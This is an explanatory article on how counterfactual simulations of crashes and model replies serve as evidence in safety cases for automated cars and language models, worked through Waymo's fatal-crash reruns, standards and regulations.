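# Counterfactual simulations as evidence for AI safety claims and in defence of AI incidents

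## What is a counterfactual simulation, and what claims rest on it?

A counterfactual simulation reruns a recorded or modelled event with one element changed, to estimate what would have happened. Accident investigators have done this on paper for decades, mostly for the courts, to work out things like whether a car would have stopped in time at a lower speed. Developers of automated driving systems (software and sensors that do all the driving within set conditions) now do it by computer, and developers of language models have begun to do something similar. Before release, developers use the results to argue that a system is safe enough, sometimes as part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an accident, they use the results to argue that a human would have done worse, or that a safeguard the system lacked would have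 helped.

### One crash, worked through

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who has stepped out from behind a parked van on a street with a 40 km/h speed limit. There is no video. The police find a 16-metre skid mark and establish that the car struck the pedestrian 4 metres past the start of the mark. Would the car still have hit the pedestrian if it had been travelling at the speed limit?

The analyst first infers the circumstances from the factual record, meaning the logs, video, measurements or reports of the event. Here the record consists of two lengths. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, a 16-metre skid implies that the car was doing about 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, when the skid began. Together, the two lengths imply an impact at about 47 km/h. The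 analyst has to assume the driver's reaction time, because tyres leave no mark while a driver is still reacting. If it was one second, the car was 19 metres from the pedestrian when the driver noticed the danger.

Next, the analyst changes only the speed, from 54 km/h to 40 km/h. The 19 metres, the one-second reaction time, the brakes and the pedestrian's position stay the same.

The analyst then computes the new outcome. If *x* is the distance at which the driver notices the danger and *t* is the reaction time, the impact speed is √(*v*² − 2*a*(*x* − *vt*)). The slower car travels 11.1 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs 8.8 metres to stop but has only 7.9, so it still hits the pedestrian, at 13 km/h. *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding* (Davis, 2001) applies the same formula to real collisions.

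A reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a common assumption among accident analysts, fits the skid marks equally well. But a driver who reacted that slowly must have noticed the pedestrian from further away, at 26.5 metres, and at 40 km/h the car would then have stopped a metre short. The same record can therefore support either a collision or no collision at 40 km/h, depending on the driver's reaction time, which nobody measured.

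The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines a counterfactual by these three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction (*Structural counterfactuals*, 2013). The analyst starts with a set of equations and some background conditions that the equations do not explain (in the example, the reaction time, the distance and the grip of the road). Abduction uses the evidence to update the probabilities of those conditions. Action replaces the equation for the changed element with a fixed value, and prediction solves the altered equations. Abduction usually leaves several sets of conditions possible, so the result should be given as a probability.

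For eight collisions on roads with a 60 km/h limit, Davis calculated the probability that a car travelling at the limit would have stopped in time. He let the reaction time range from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and the road grip from that of worn asphalt to that of new concrete. The probabilities ranged from 3% to 76%, and they add up to about 3.8 collisions prevented. Two conventional reconstructions, each using a single best guess for every unknown, gave totals of three and one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the general point that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the causal model, including how it treats what nobody observed.

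Without abduction, a simulation shows only what usually happens at 40 km/h, which may differ from what would have happened in this case. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, illustrates the difference with a game in which a player bets a dollar on a fair coin. Guessing heads or tails wins half the time, so on average the choice makes no difference. But a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found the same problem in driving world models, which generate video of how a traffic scene continues. In one episode, a red car emerged from a side street. The researchers gave a model the footage from before that moment and asked it to generate the view if the filming car had accelerated. The model produced a plausible future that did not preserve the red car's emergence,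 though a rerun of the same simulated world showed that the red car would still have come out.

The choice of which element to change matters as much. Davis's *Indirect Clinical Evidence of Driver Inattention as a Cause of Crashes* includes a video of seven cars braking in a line on a freeway, where the seventh hit the sixth. The seventh driver reacted in about 1.7 seconds, which is ordinary, but the third driver, who hit nobody, took 4.2 seconds. When Davis reduced the third driver's reaction time to 2 seconds and changed nothing else, the seventh car needed much gentler braking to stop in time, and the collision probably would not have happened. An analyst who varied only the behaviour of the drivers who collided would have missed the effect of the third driver's delay.

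Leaving "all else alone" is harder when other people on the road would react to the change. Waymo, an American developer of automated cars, simulates what its test cars would have done if the trained operator had not taken over the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical case in which the software starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator takes over and keeps up the speed. In the simulation without the takeover, the car slows and the car behind runs into it, because the car behind repeats its recorded path. A real driver would probably have braked, so the analyst has to hold fixed the following driver's way of reacting, which requires another model to simulate those reactions.

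### What anyone can check

Nobody can check a counterfactual simulation against what would have happened, because the event happened only once and in only one version. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. We can never observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, so we can never observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland describes two solutions, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test. A scientist can assume that things behave the same way each time, as most people do when they flick a light switch, or a statistician can estimate an average effect over many cases instead of the effect in one. A reconstruction of a single crash relies mainly on the first solution, assuming that brakes and tyres work in the rerun as they did on the day.

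Researchers can still check a counterfactual simulation in three ways. They can test the parts of the model separately. Davis, for example, took the relation between impact speed and how far a pedestrian is thrown from 55 crash tests with dummies, and the range of reaction times from experiments in which drivers had to brake unexpectedly. They can also test the method in an artificial world, as Zhang and colleagues did, because a simulator can run the same traffic twice under different actions and show what would have happened otherwise. Finally, they can use the method to predict future events and compare the predictions with what happens. Good results on all three are a reason to trust the method in general, but they don't reveal how quickly the driver in the example reacted. The answer about a particular crash still depends on facts that its record did not establish.

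### Four different claims

Developers rest at least four claims on simulations of this kind, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most familiar claim is that the machine would have avoided accidents that humans had. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. Each simulation replaced one human driver with Waymo's software and kept the road and the other party's reconstructed approach the same. There were 91 simulations because, in many two-vehicle crashes, the software was tested both as the initiator, whose action starts the conflict, and as the responder, who must react to it. All the cases are crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot include a kind of accident that only software causes.

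A company can also replace the machine with a human and claim that the human would have done worse in the same accident. After one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the impact speed at under 6 mph, compared with about 14 mph if a fully attentive human had been driving. The human in this comparison is a reference driver, a mathematical model used as the standard of comparison. The child's movements and the situation the car was already in stay fixed. If that situation includes the car's speed on approach, the comparison leaves out a human who would have slowed down earlier.

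A third claim concerns a missing safeguard. In March 2018 a test vehicle running Uber's developmental driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the board its newer software would have recognised the pedestrian and triggered controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That claim changes the software version but keeps the pedestrian's path and the car's approach. It is weakened by hindsight, because Uber had revised the software after the crash and the reviews that followed. Schwall and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning each takeover with the software that was on the car that day, reasoning that the latest version had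 benefited from lessons drawn from those events and could give misleading results.

The last claim is a forecast that a new system will behave in a stated way once released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast. Changing the model while holding the openings fixed assumes that people will bring much the same conversations to the new model as to the old. After release, OpenAI can compare the forecast with the share of bad replies in real traffic. In Pearl's terms, the forecast is a prospective counterfactual, which an experiment can in principle settle, whereas claims about past accidents are retrospective and often can't be tested by experiment.

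Companies themselves go from claims about one accident to claims about safety in general. Waymo called the lower impact speed in Santa Monica a demonstration of its software's "material safety benefit". If the comparison is accurate, it supports a claim about that one collision. A general safety benefit depends on how often the cars will hit people, and how hard, over all their driving, which a simulation of one accident does not establish.

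### Finding faults and proving safety

Engineers also run these simulations to find out what is wrong with a system. One bad result is enough for that, even if the case isn't typical. Schwall and colleagues explain that when a rerun of an operator's takeover reveals a way to improve the software, Waymo's engineers use the run to develop and test changes, and they add the event to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. If the simulation wrongly predicted a collision, the engineers have only lost some time.

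Counterfactual simulations can also be used to search for dangerous situations. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) starts from ordinary recorded driving and gradually makes the other road users misbehave more, for example by leaving them distracted for longer, until a collision becomes likely. The smallest misbehaviour that makes a collision likely is the car's safety margin in that episode. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a similar search that starts from real crashes. Such searches are good for finding faults, but they give a poor estimate of how often the car will crash unless one also knows how often the bad cases occur.

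Simulations can support a claim of safety only if they cover the situations the system will meet, in roughly the proportions it will meet them. If a fault causes a crash on one drive in 10,000, a thousand randomly chosen simulated drives will miss it about nine times in ten, so seeing no crashes in them is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Choosing drives that resemble past human crashes may not help if the fault occurs in situations that humans handle easily. An over-optimistic simulation also does more damage here, because each collision it fails to reproduce counts as a success.

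Waymo's takeover simulations served both purposes. Over about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, they yielded 29 simulated contacts, in addition to 18 real ones. Because the company simulated what followed the takeovers across all of that driving, the total gives some indication of how often the software would have hit something in those conditions. The conditions were limited (no roads with limits above 45 mph, no driverless trips in heavy rain), and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Williams and colleagues likewise use one set of simulated replies both to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed and to estimate how common the known kinds will be. Drawing the conversation openings evenly from real traffic solves much of the coverage problem, but the sample may still be too small to contain a rare fault, and the auditors may not recognise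 one if it appears.

### When the developer runs the simulation

Most of these results come from the company whose product is in question. Zanardi and colleagues observed in 2023 that manufacturers carry out most safety assessments of automated cars themselves, with little or no outside evaluation. Waymo published its 14 mph figure in the same post that announced that the federal road safety regulator intended to investigate the collision. A company in that position wants a particular answer, and it also holds the logs, chooses the model of the human and decides what to publish. In the invented crash above, a half-second difference in assumed reaction time turned a collision into a near miss, so an analyst could reach a preferred result through the choice of assumptions, without falsifying anything.

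That is a strong reason to ask for the inputs and rerun the calculation, but it is not evidence that the figure is wrong, since the braking formula gives the same result whoever enters the numbers. Companies sometimes publish results that do not suit them. Williams and colleagues preregistered their predictions, fixing them and the scoring rules before seeing the outcomes. They reported that their method did no better than assuming nothing would change from the previous model, and that one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as they had forecast. Reporting this counts in their favour, though an outsider cannot tell what a company has left unpublished.

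Outsiders can do some checking without the company's help. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative data on language models are often available only to the laboratories that built them. However, Williams and colleagues also ran simulations starting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and these forecasts were weaker but still useful. For cars, Zanardi and colleagues show how to put bounds on the safety margin when the driving software is secret. The evaluator computes the margin once as if the car did not react at all and once as if it reacted as well as physically possible, and the true margin lies between the two.

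## How does a simulation become evidence in a safety case?

A simulation produces a number, such as an impact speed or a count of collisions avoided. In a safety case, engineers turn that number into evidence by writing down which claim it supports and what else must be true for it to do so. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI systems, and fields from healthcare to high-rise building have since adopted it.

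### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim, for instance that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in a particular city. The evidence includes test results, logs and simulation outputs. The argument connects the two, usually by breaking the top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for some piece of evidence to bear on it directly. A defeater is a reason that would make the argument fail. It may contradict a claim, as a simulated rerun in which the car kills someone would, or it may show that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. For example, a perfectly accurate simulation of driving in Phoenix is weak evidence that a car is safe in Oslo in January.

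UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, takes this approach. UL describes its standard as claim-based, and the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added lorries. Waymo's practice is similar. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company described approving each release in a readiness review and then monitoring whether the cars met the metrics on which the approval was based. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's later method, which adds a Case Credibility Assessment to test whether the structure of claims, arguments and evidence deserves trust.

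Safety cases for advanced AI now sometimes include a written list of defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents one for an AI agent working inside a company called RobotCorp. Each defeater is listed with the part of the case it challenges, and some remain open. An open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, but it does not by itself mean the case will fail. Its effect depends on what else supports the claim. Many of the RobotCorp defeaters would defeat an argument that the agent is incapable of doing harm, but they matter less in this case because it also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

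### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city. The top claim of its safety case is that the taxis will cause fewer serious injuries per kilometre than human drivers do there. In this invented example, human drivers in the city cause 20 serious injuries per 100 million km. The company reconstructs the crashes that caused 100 of those injuries and reruns each crash in simulation, with its software in place of the driver who initiated it. In the simulations, 30 of the 100 injuries still happen. Since 30% of 20 is 6, the company estimates that its taxis would cause 6 serious injuries per 100 million km.

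To get from the reruns to that rate, the company needs at least five supporting claims.

One assumption is that the record is accurate. Many of the reconstructions will rely on police reports, with no video. In a typical case, the human driver turned across the path of an oncoming car, and in the simulation the software waits for a larger gap. A defeater would be that investigators tended to underestimate the oncoming car's speed, so that some of the gaps the software accepted would have been too short in reality. Suppose that raising those speeds by 10% adds 8 injuries, for a total of 38.

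The company also has to show that it is comparing its taxis with the right human drivers. The figure of 20 covers all driving in the city, including drunk driving at night and driving on fast roads that the taxis will not use. On the taxis' own roads and at their own hours, human drivers might cause only 12 serious injuries per 100 million km. European law points to this lower figure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one that exceeds the risk of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The United Nations rules of June 2026 instead require an automated system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A competent driver presumably does better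 than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers.

The simulated world must also respond as the real one would. If the company uses log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements, like the following car in Waymo's takeover example. In some of the original crashes, the oncoming driver braked hard on seeing the other car turn. The rerun keeps that braking even where the software has not yet moved and the driver has no reason to brake. Without braking, the driver would have arrived sooner, perhaps just as the software began its turn. Suppose this defeater brings back another 5 injuries, making 43. A closed-loop simulation, in which the other drivers react, would avoid the problem, provided its model of their reactions is right.

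The cases must also represent the intended use. Like Waymo's Chandler cases, all 100 are human crashes, so they leave out introduced harm, which is harm the software causes in situations where humans cause none. When the company puts its taxis' rate at 6, it assumes that introduced harm is zero. If *h* is the human rate, *r* the share of injuries that remain in the reruns and *n* the rate of introduced harm, the taxis' rate is *rh* + *n*, and the top claim is true only if *n* is less than (1 − *r*)*h*. On the company's own figures, *n* must be below 14 per 100 million km, and no number of these reruns can show that it is.

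Finally, the simulated system must be the one that will be deployed. If the company did its reruns in March and then changed the software before the June launch to brake less readily for uncertain detections, the March results would describe a different system from the one released. The same defeater applies if the simulation gave the software the exact position of every pedestrian, because on the road the software will have to find pedestrians with cameras and radar. Repeating the reruns with the release version and realistic sensor data would address both problems.

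These defeaters are more dangerous together than separately. Suppose the true rate of introduced harm is 8. If the only other change is correcting the reruns, the taxis cause 16.6 serious injuries per 100 million km against 20 for humans, and the top claim still holds. If the only other change is the lower human rate, the claim holds narrowly, at 11.6 against 12. With both changes, the figures are 13.2 for the taxis and 12 for humans, and the claim is false. A reviewer who judged each defeater tolerable on its own would have approved the taxis.

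Supporting claims can also share a weakness. The RobotCorp table lists one example, in which two claims rest on the same proxy evaluation instead of independent ones. In the taxi case, the human injury rate and many of the reconstructions are based on police reports, so a consistent error in how officers fill in forms could distort both.

### Checking the simulator

Engineers use four kinds of check on a simulation, and each answers a different doubt.

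Verification checks whether the program correctly solves the equations its developers chose. One method is to compare the program's output with an exact answer. For the car in the earlier pedestrian crash, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of 8.8 metres from 40 km/h, and a sound simulator should reproduce that. If the simulator updates positions ten times a second, a car at 40 km/h moves 1.1 metres per step. Unless the program handles the steps carefully, it can misplace the car by a metre, which could decide whether the simulated car hits the pedestrian.

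Validation establishes whether the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. The taxi company could brake a real taxi on a test track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. A program can pass every verification test and still fail validation, for example because its equations assume dry asphalt and the crash happened in the rain. The company can validate the parts, such as brakes, sensors and typical reactions, but it has to extrapolate to serious crashes that it cannot stage. The European Commission sensibly requires manufacturers to pick enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way outside them, though nobody can fully demonstrate that it will.

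Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to find which ones change the result. Raising the oncoming cars' speeds by 10% in the taxi example was a small sensitivity analysis, and it showed that the company should look for video of those crashes before spending money on a better tyre model.

Uncertainty analysis then carries the uncertainty in all the inputs through to the result, so that the company reports a range instead of a single figure. With only 100 cases, chance alone gives a range of about 22% to 40% for the share of injuries that remain, before any uncertainty about speeds or reactions is included. The European rules cover uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and its structure, and they suggest comparing different modelling approaches to gauge the structural uncertainty. They also separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced by more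 study, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from real variation and cannot. This distinction is harder to apply to past events. Road grip varies from day to day, so in a forecast the uncertainty about it is partly aleatory. On the day of a particular crash, grip had one value, so the uncertainty is epistemic, but more study may not reduce it if nobody measured the grip at the time.

### Grading a model for a stated use

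The main standards judge a model against a stated use, because none of these checks shows that a model is good in general. A model of braking may be adequate for comparing two brake designs but useless for estimating how many people a taxi fleet will injure.

The most explicit scheme is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Engineers first rate how much depends on the model. They consider the consequences of a wrong decision, up to death or the loss of the mission, and the model's influence on the decision, from 1 (ample observations of the real system exist) to 5 (the model is the only information available). The reruns would have an influence of 4 or 5 before the taxis have driven in the city, and 1 after enough real driving. So the demands on the model are heaviest when there is little real data to check it against.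 If the claim is that a human would have done worse in one past accident, the influence rating can hardly fall in this way, because nobody can observe what a human driver would have done in that accident.

NASA's engineers then grade the model from 0 to 4 on five factors covering its development, and grade each set of results on six more. A 0 means insufficient evidence. For validation, a 1 means that the concept behind the model is sound and fits the problem. A 2 requires agreement with measurements from a similar system, a 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment, and a 4 requires agreement with the real system in its actual environment over its full range of operation. Track tests of a real taxi might earn the braking model a 3. It would be much harder to earn more than a 2 for a model of how other drivers react in the seconds before a serious crash. NASA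 advises against combining the grades, so excellent verification cannot make up for weak validation. A draft revision of the accompanying handbook adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models (NASA, 2026).

ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published in 2018 for models of medical devices, follows a similar principle. It requires more rigour when the model has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision could do more harm.

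Under the European regulation, an approval authority examines the manufacturer's evidence on five matters but does not grade it: how the manufacturer manages the simulator, who built and used it, what it assumes, where its data came from, and how it performed in verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. The outcome is an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator. The manufacturer must keep every simulator version that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. It must also justify how far the simulator may differ from reality, but the regulation sets no numerical limit, so the manufacturer in effect proposes its own. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March, mostly to cover automated valet parking, and left the part on simulation unchanged.

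The United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In March, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises a draft under which authorities would evaluate whether a simulation is suitable evidence and could require demonstrations, audits or further tests. How strictly they will do so is still unclear. The guidance on interpreting the rules was itself a draft in the spring and was expected to be restructured for a September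 meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Each country decides through its own process whether to incorporate the global regulation, as the American road safety regulator NHTSA explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

### The pull towards favourable evidence

The people who write a safety case know its conclusion before they begin. The European application form even has an entry for the manufacturer's statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to find support for it and to stop looking once they have enough.

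This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the taxi company's simulator gets one rerun in ten wrong, in either direction. Of the 30 reruns that end in a serious injury, 3 are false alarms, and of the 70 that end well, 7 should have ended in an injury. The engineers naturally investigate the 30 bad results and correct the 3 false alarms. Nobody investigates the good results, so the 7 missed injuries stay uncounted. The company reports 27 injuries when the true total is 34, even though every correction it made was right.

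Independent review is the usual remedy, and how well it works depends on what the reviewers do. Under the NASA standard, review by colleagues inside the organisation can earn at most a 2, while a 4 requires independent reviewers to reproduce the outcomes. European authorities must assess the manufacturer's documents and can choose to carry out physical tests. In the taxi company's case, reviewers would probably discover the lopsided checking if they reran a random sample of the 70 good results, but probably not if they only read the documents, since every correction in them is sound.

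A list of defeaters also counters the same tendency, because the authors have to write down what would defeat their own case. The RobotCorp list includes the possibility that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The authors leave this defeater open and concede that it "cannot be solved with more evidence". Such a list is still limited to what its authors thought of and were willing to write down. A standard such as UL 4600 helps a little, because outsiders chose the topics that the case must address.

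The remaining remedy is to correct a bad safety case using evidence collected after release. European manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and report on their vehicles' performance every year, and the UN rules also require continuous monitoring. This is the only remedy that can reveal introduced harm nobody imagined, but it is slow, and people may get hurt in the meantime. Over 10 million km, human drivers in the example would cause 2 serious injuries on average, and taxis as safe as the simulation suggests would cause 0.6, a difference easily obscured by random variation. Over 50 million km, the averages are 10 and 3, which is usually enough to tell them apart, but 1,000 taxis that each cover 50,000 km a year would need a year to drive that far. Minor collisions and emergency manoeuvres are more common and give an earlier warning, and the European rules class them as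 safety-relevant occurrences.

Even here the manufacturer writes the report, and must demonstrate in it that "no inconsistencies are detected" with the performance assessed before release. Another provision, which may be more useful, lets the authorities request the supporting data and look for inconsistencies themselves.

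## Would automated cars have avoided past fatal crashes?

Developers need simulation most for studying deaths, which are too rare to measure before a service starts. Figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) imply that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles on urban roads other than freeways. Average human drivers would probably have covered the 6.1 million miles behind Waymo's takeover simulations without a death. So the company's researchers turned to crashes that had already killed people. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports the full study behind the Chandler reruns, which used the software that Waymo intended for its driverless taxis in February 2021.

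### From 107 crashes to 91 simulations

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes that Arizona recorded in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, between 2008 and 2017. They requested the files from the state and the city police, received usable material on 92 crashes, and dropped one of those because the road had since changed. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the remaining 91 from police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements and, where available, surveillance footage and data from the cars' recorders. The engineers did not know that Waymo was behind the work or what it was for, which removes one obvious source of bias in the company's favour.

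The researchers considered replacing only the first two parties to collide in each crash, 166 in all. Because the software drives a car, they left out 56 parties that were not ordinary light vehicles, mostly motorcyclists (29) and pedestrians (17). They left out 19 more because Waymo had no suitable map of the route or because the speed limit was above 45 mph. That left 91 drivers (52 initiators and 39 responders) in 72 crashes. About a third of Chandler's fatal crashes were therefore not simulated, so even if the software had avoided every simulated crash, that would not mean Waymo's cars could have prevented every death in the city.

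### Putting the software on a collision course

Simply replacing the driver with Waymo's software would have made the test too easy. Suppose a driver doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone hits a car that has run a stop sign. Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it takes control 200 metres before the junction, it arrives three seconds later than the human did. By then the other car, at 30 mph, has travelled another 40 metres. The simulation would show no crash, but only because the software arrived later.

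Scanlon and colleagues therefore aligned the two cars in time. When the software was the responder in a case like this one, they first found the point at which the human driver began to brake or swerve. They removed that evasive action and extended the car's path as if the other car were not there, to find where the two paths would cross. Then they ran the software along the same route, again without the other car, and shifted its timing until both cars would reach the crossing point together. Finally, they moved the software's starting point back until the other car was out of sensor range, restored the other car and ran the simulation.

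For most drivers who had run a red light, the researchers worked out the timing with an artificial green light, then restored the red for the real run. For a car that had drifted off the road, they matched the moment the drift began.

In the simulation, the other car kept going whatever happened, even if its driver had braked in reality. Unlike in the taxi example, the software therefore could not benefit from recorded braking. This probably makes the test somewhat harder than real life, because many drivers brake before a collision.

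Because of this alignment, the simulations estimate whether the software could have handled the same conflict if it had met it. They do not establish whether the person who died would have lived if a Waymo car had been on the road that day, since a car keeping to the speed limit might have missed the encounter altogether. The first question is more useful for judging a driving system, because arriving three seconds later is as likely to put a car into a conflict as to keep it out of one.

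### What the software avoided, and what it did not

The software avoided all 52 crashes as the initiator and never had to brake or steer hard. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%), 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre.

In three of them, another car hit the simulated Waymo from behind: once while it waited at a red light, once as it moved off after the light changed, and once as it drove at a constant speed. The outcome matched the original each time, and it is hard to see how any driver in front could have avoided the crash.

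In the other four crashes, someone turned left across the software's path at the last moment. The software took evasive action each time and hit the turning vehicle at a lower speed than the human driver had. In the best case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst case, where the turning vehicle was a motorcycle, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

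The 82% is less certain than it looks. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result, but those repetitions varied only the software and the simulator. Apart from some unknown traffic-light timings, they reconstructed each crash with a single set of speeds and positions. Davis's collisions showed that the answer can change a great deal when an analyst varies the quantities nobody measured. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the software avoided some of the junction crashes by small margins, and that it might have avoided some of the others under slightly different conditions. If four of the 32 successes had been failures, the figure would drop to 72%.

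The reconstructions mostly left out traffic that took no part in the crash, which clearly favours the software. A queue of cars that hid a pedestrian from the human driver would not have hidden the pedestrian from the simulated sensors. The software avoided all ten crashes in which it had to respond to a pedestrian. In nine of them, the pedestrian crossed its path without right of way, a situation in which a car blocking the view would matter.

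### Does the initiator result only show that the software obeys the rules?

Automated cars would have avoided a large share of these crashes. Of the 52 initiators, 13 had run a red light and ten had drifted out of their lane or lost control. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane would avoid those 23 crashes almost by definition. Another 24 had turned or driven across traffic that had priority. The remaining five included two drivers who ran into cars waiting at a red light and one who drove off with a skateboarder holding on to the back.

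This makes the result stronger in one respect, because errors in the police reports hardly matter. A car that stops at a red light will not hit the crossing traffic, whether that traffic was doing 35 mph or 50. A fleet that never ran red lights would also prevent the deaths that drivers now cause by running them.

But the perfect score is weak evidence of skill, because any sober and careful human would probably have avoided the same 23 crashes, and the study compared the software only with drivers who had caused a fatal one. The 24 crossing cases are a better test, because the software had to judge whether a gap was long enough. The reconstructed speed of the approaching vehicle matters in these cases, as it did in the taxi example.

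The result also depends on the software obeying the rules as reliably on real roads as it does in the simulator, where the map is up to date, the sensors perform at their average level and nothing fails. It does not always do so. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo has had to recall almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Rerunning old human crashes could not have revealed that problem.

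### An attentive human in the same conflicts

Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so doing better than them is a low standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set a higher one by putting a model of a sober human who is always looking at the danger into the same conflicts.

The human model takes over from Waymo's software only when the emergency begins, and it starts with the software's speed and position, so the study compares the two only on last-moment braking and steering. This left 16 of the 39 responder cases, after the researchers excluded the three rear-end collisions and the 20 crashes that the software had avoided without an emergency manoeuvre. In those 16 conflicts, the software avoided 12 collisions and the human model avoided ten. Compared with the original crashes, the software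 cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and the human model by 84%.

Sixteen cases are weak evidence. Neither driver collided in ten of them, and both did in four. The difference of 12 to ten therefore comes from the other two conflicts, in which only the software avoided a collision. If the two drivers were equally good, two conflicts that only one driver avoided would both favour the same driver half the time.

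The injury estimates are somewhat better evidence. In all six conflicts where the software, the human model or both collided, the software's estimated injury risk was lower. If the two were equally good drivers, one of them would have the lower risk in all six about 3% of the time by chance. But the six conflicts are not independent tests, because in each one someone turned left across the car's path and the software did better mainly by reacting sooner. In three of them, the human model had not begun to brake or steer by the time of the collision. The model uses a single best estimate of the reaction time in each case, so a modest error in how it treats left turns could shrink or widen the gap in all six at once.

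The gap of nine percentage points is also small in absolute terms. Each conflict counts as at most one expected serious injury, so nine points over 16 conflicts comes to fewer than one and a half injuries. The study reasonably supports the claim that in the last seconds before these crashes the software would have done about as well as an attentive human, and probably better when someone turned across its path. It can't show that Waymo's cars will injure fewer people than attentive humans do, because it treats everything before those seconds as the same for both.

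The researchers' claims have become more modest. The 2022 abstract suggested that outperforming such a benchmark could be used to demonstrate that fatal and serious-injury crashes will fall. The version that Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) published through the engineering society SAE International in April 2026 kept the same numbers but omitted that sentence.

### What has happened on the road

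After its first million miles with no human driver, Waymo (2023) cited the fatal-crash study, among other data, to support its claim that its software can reduce deaths. Average human drivers would have had about 0.02 fatal crashes over that distance, so the road data provided almost no evidence about deaths, and the claim depended on the simulations and other tests. Much more driving data is now available for comparison.

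The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, released an independent study in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues used the crash reports that companies running automated cars must file with the federal regulator, covering July 2021 to December 2024. They compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Because Waymo had to report even scrapes that human drivers wouldn't report to the police, the three researchers read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

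On that basis, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

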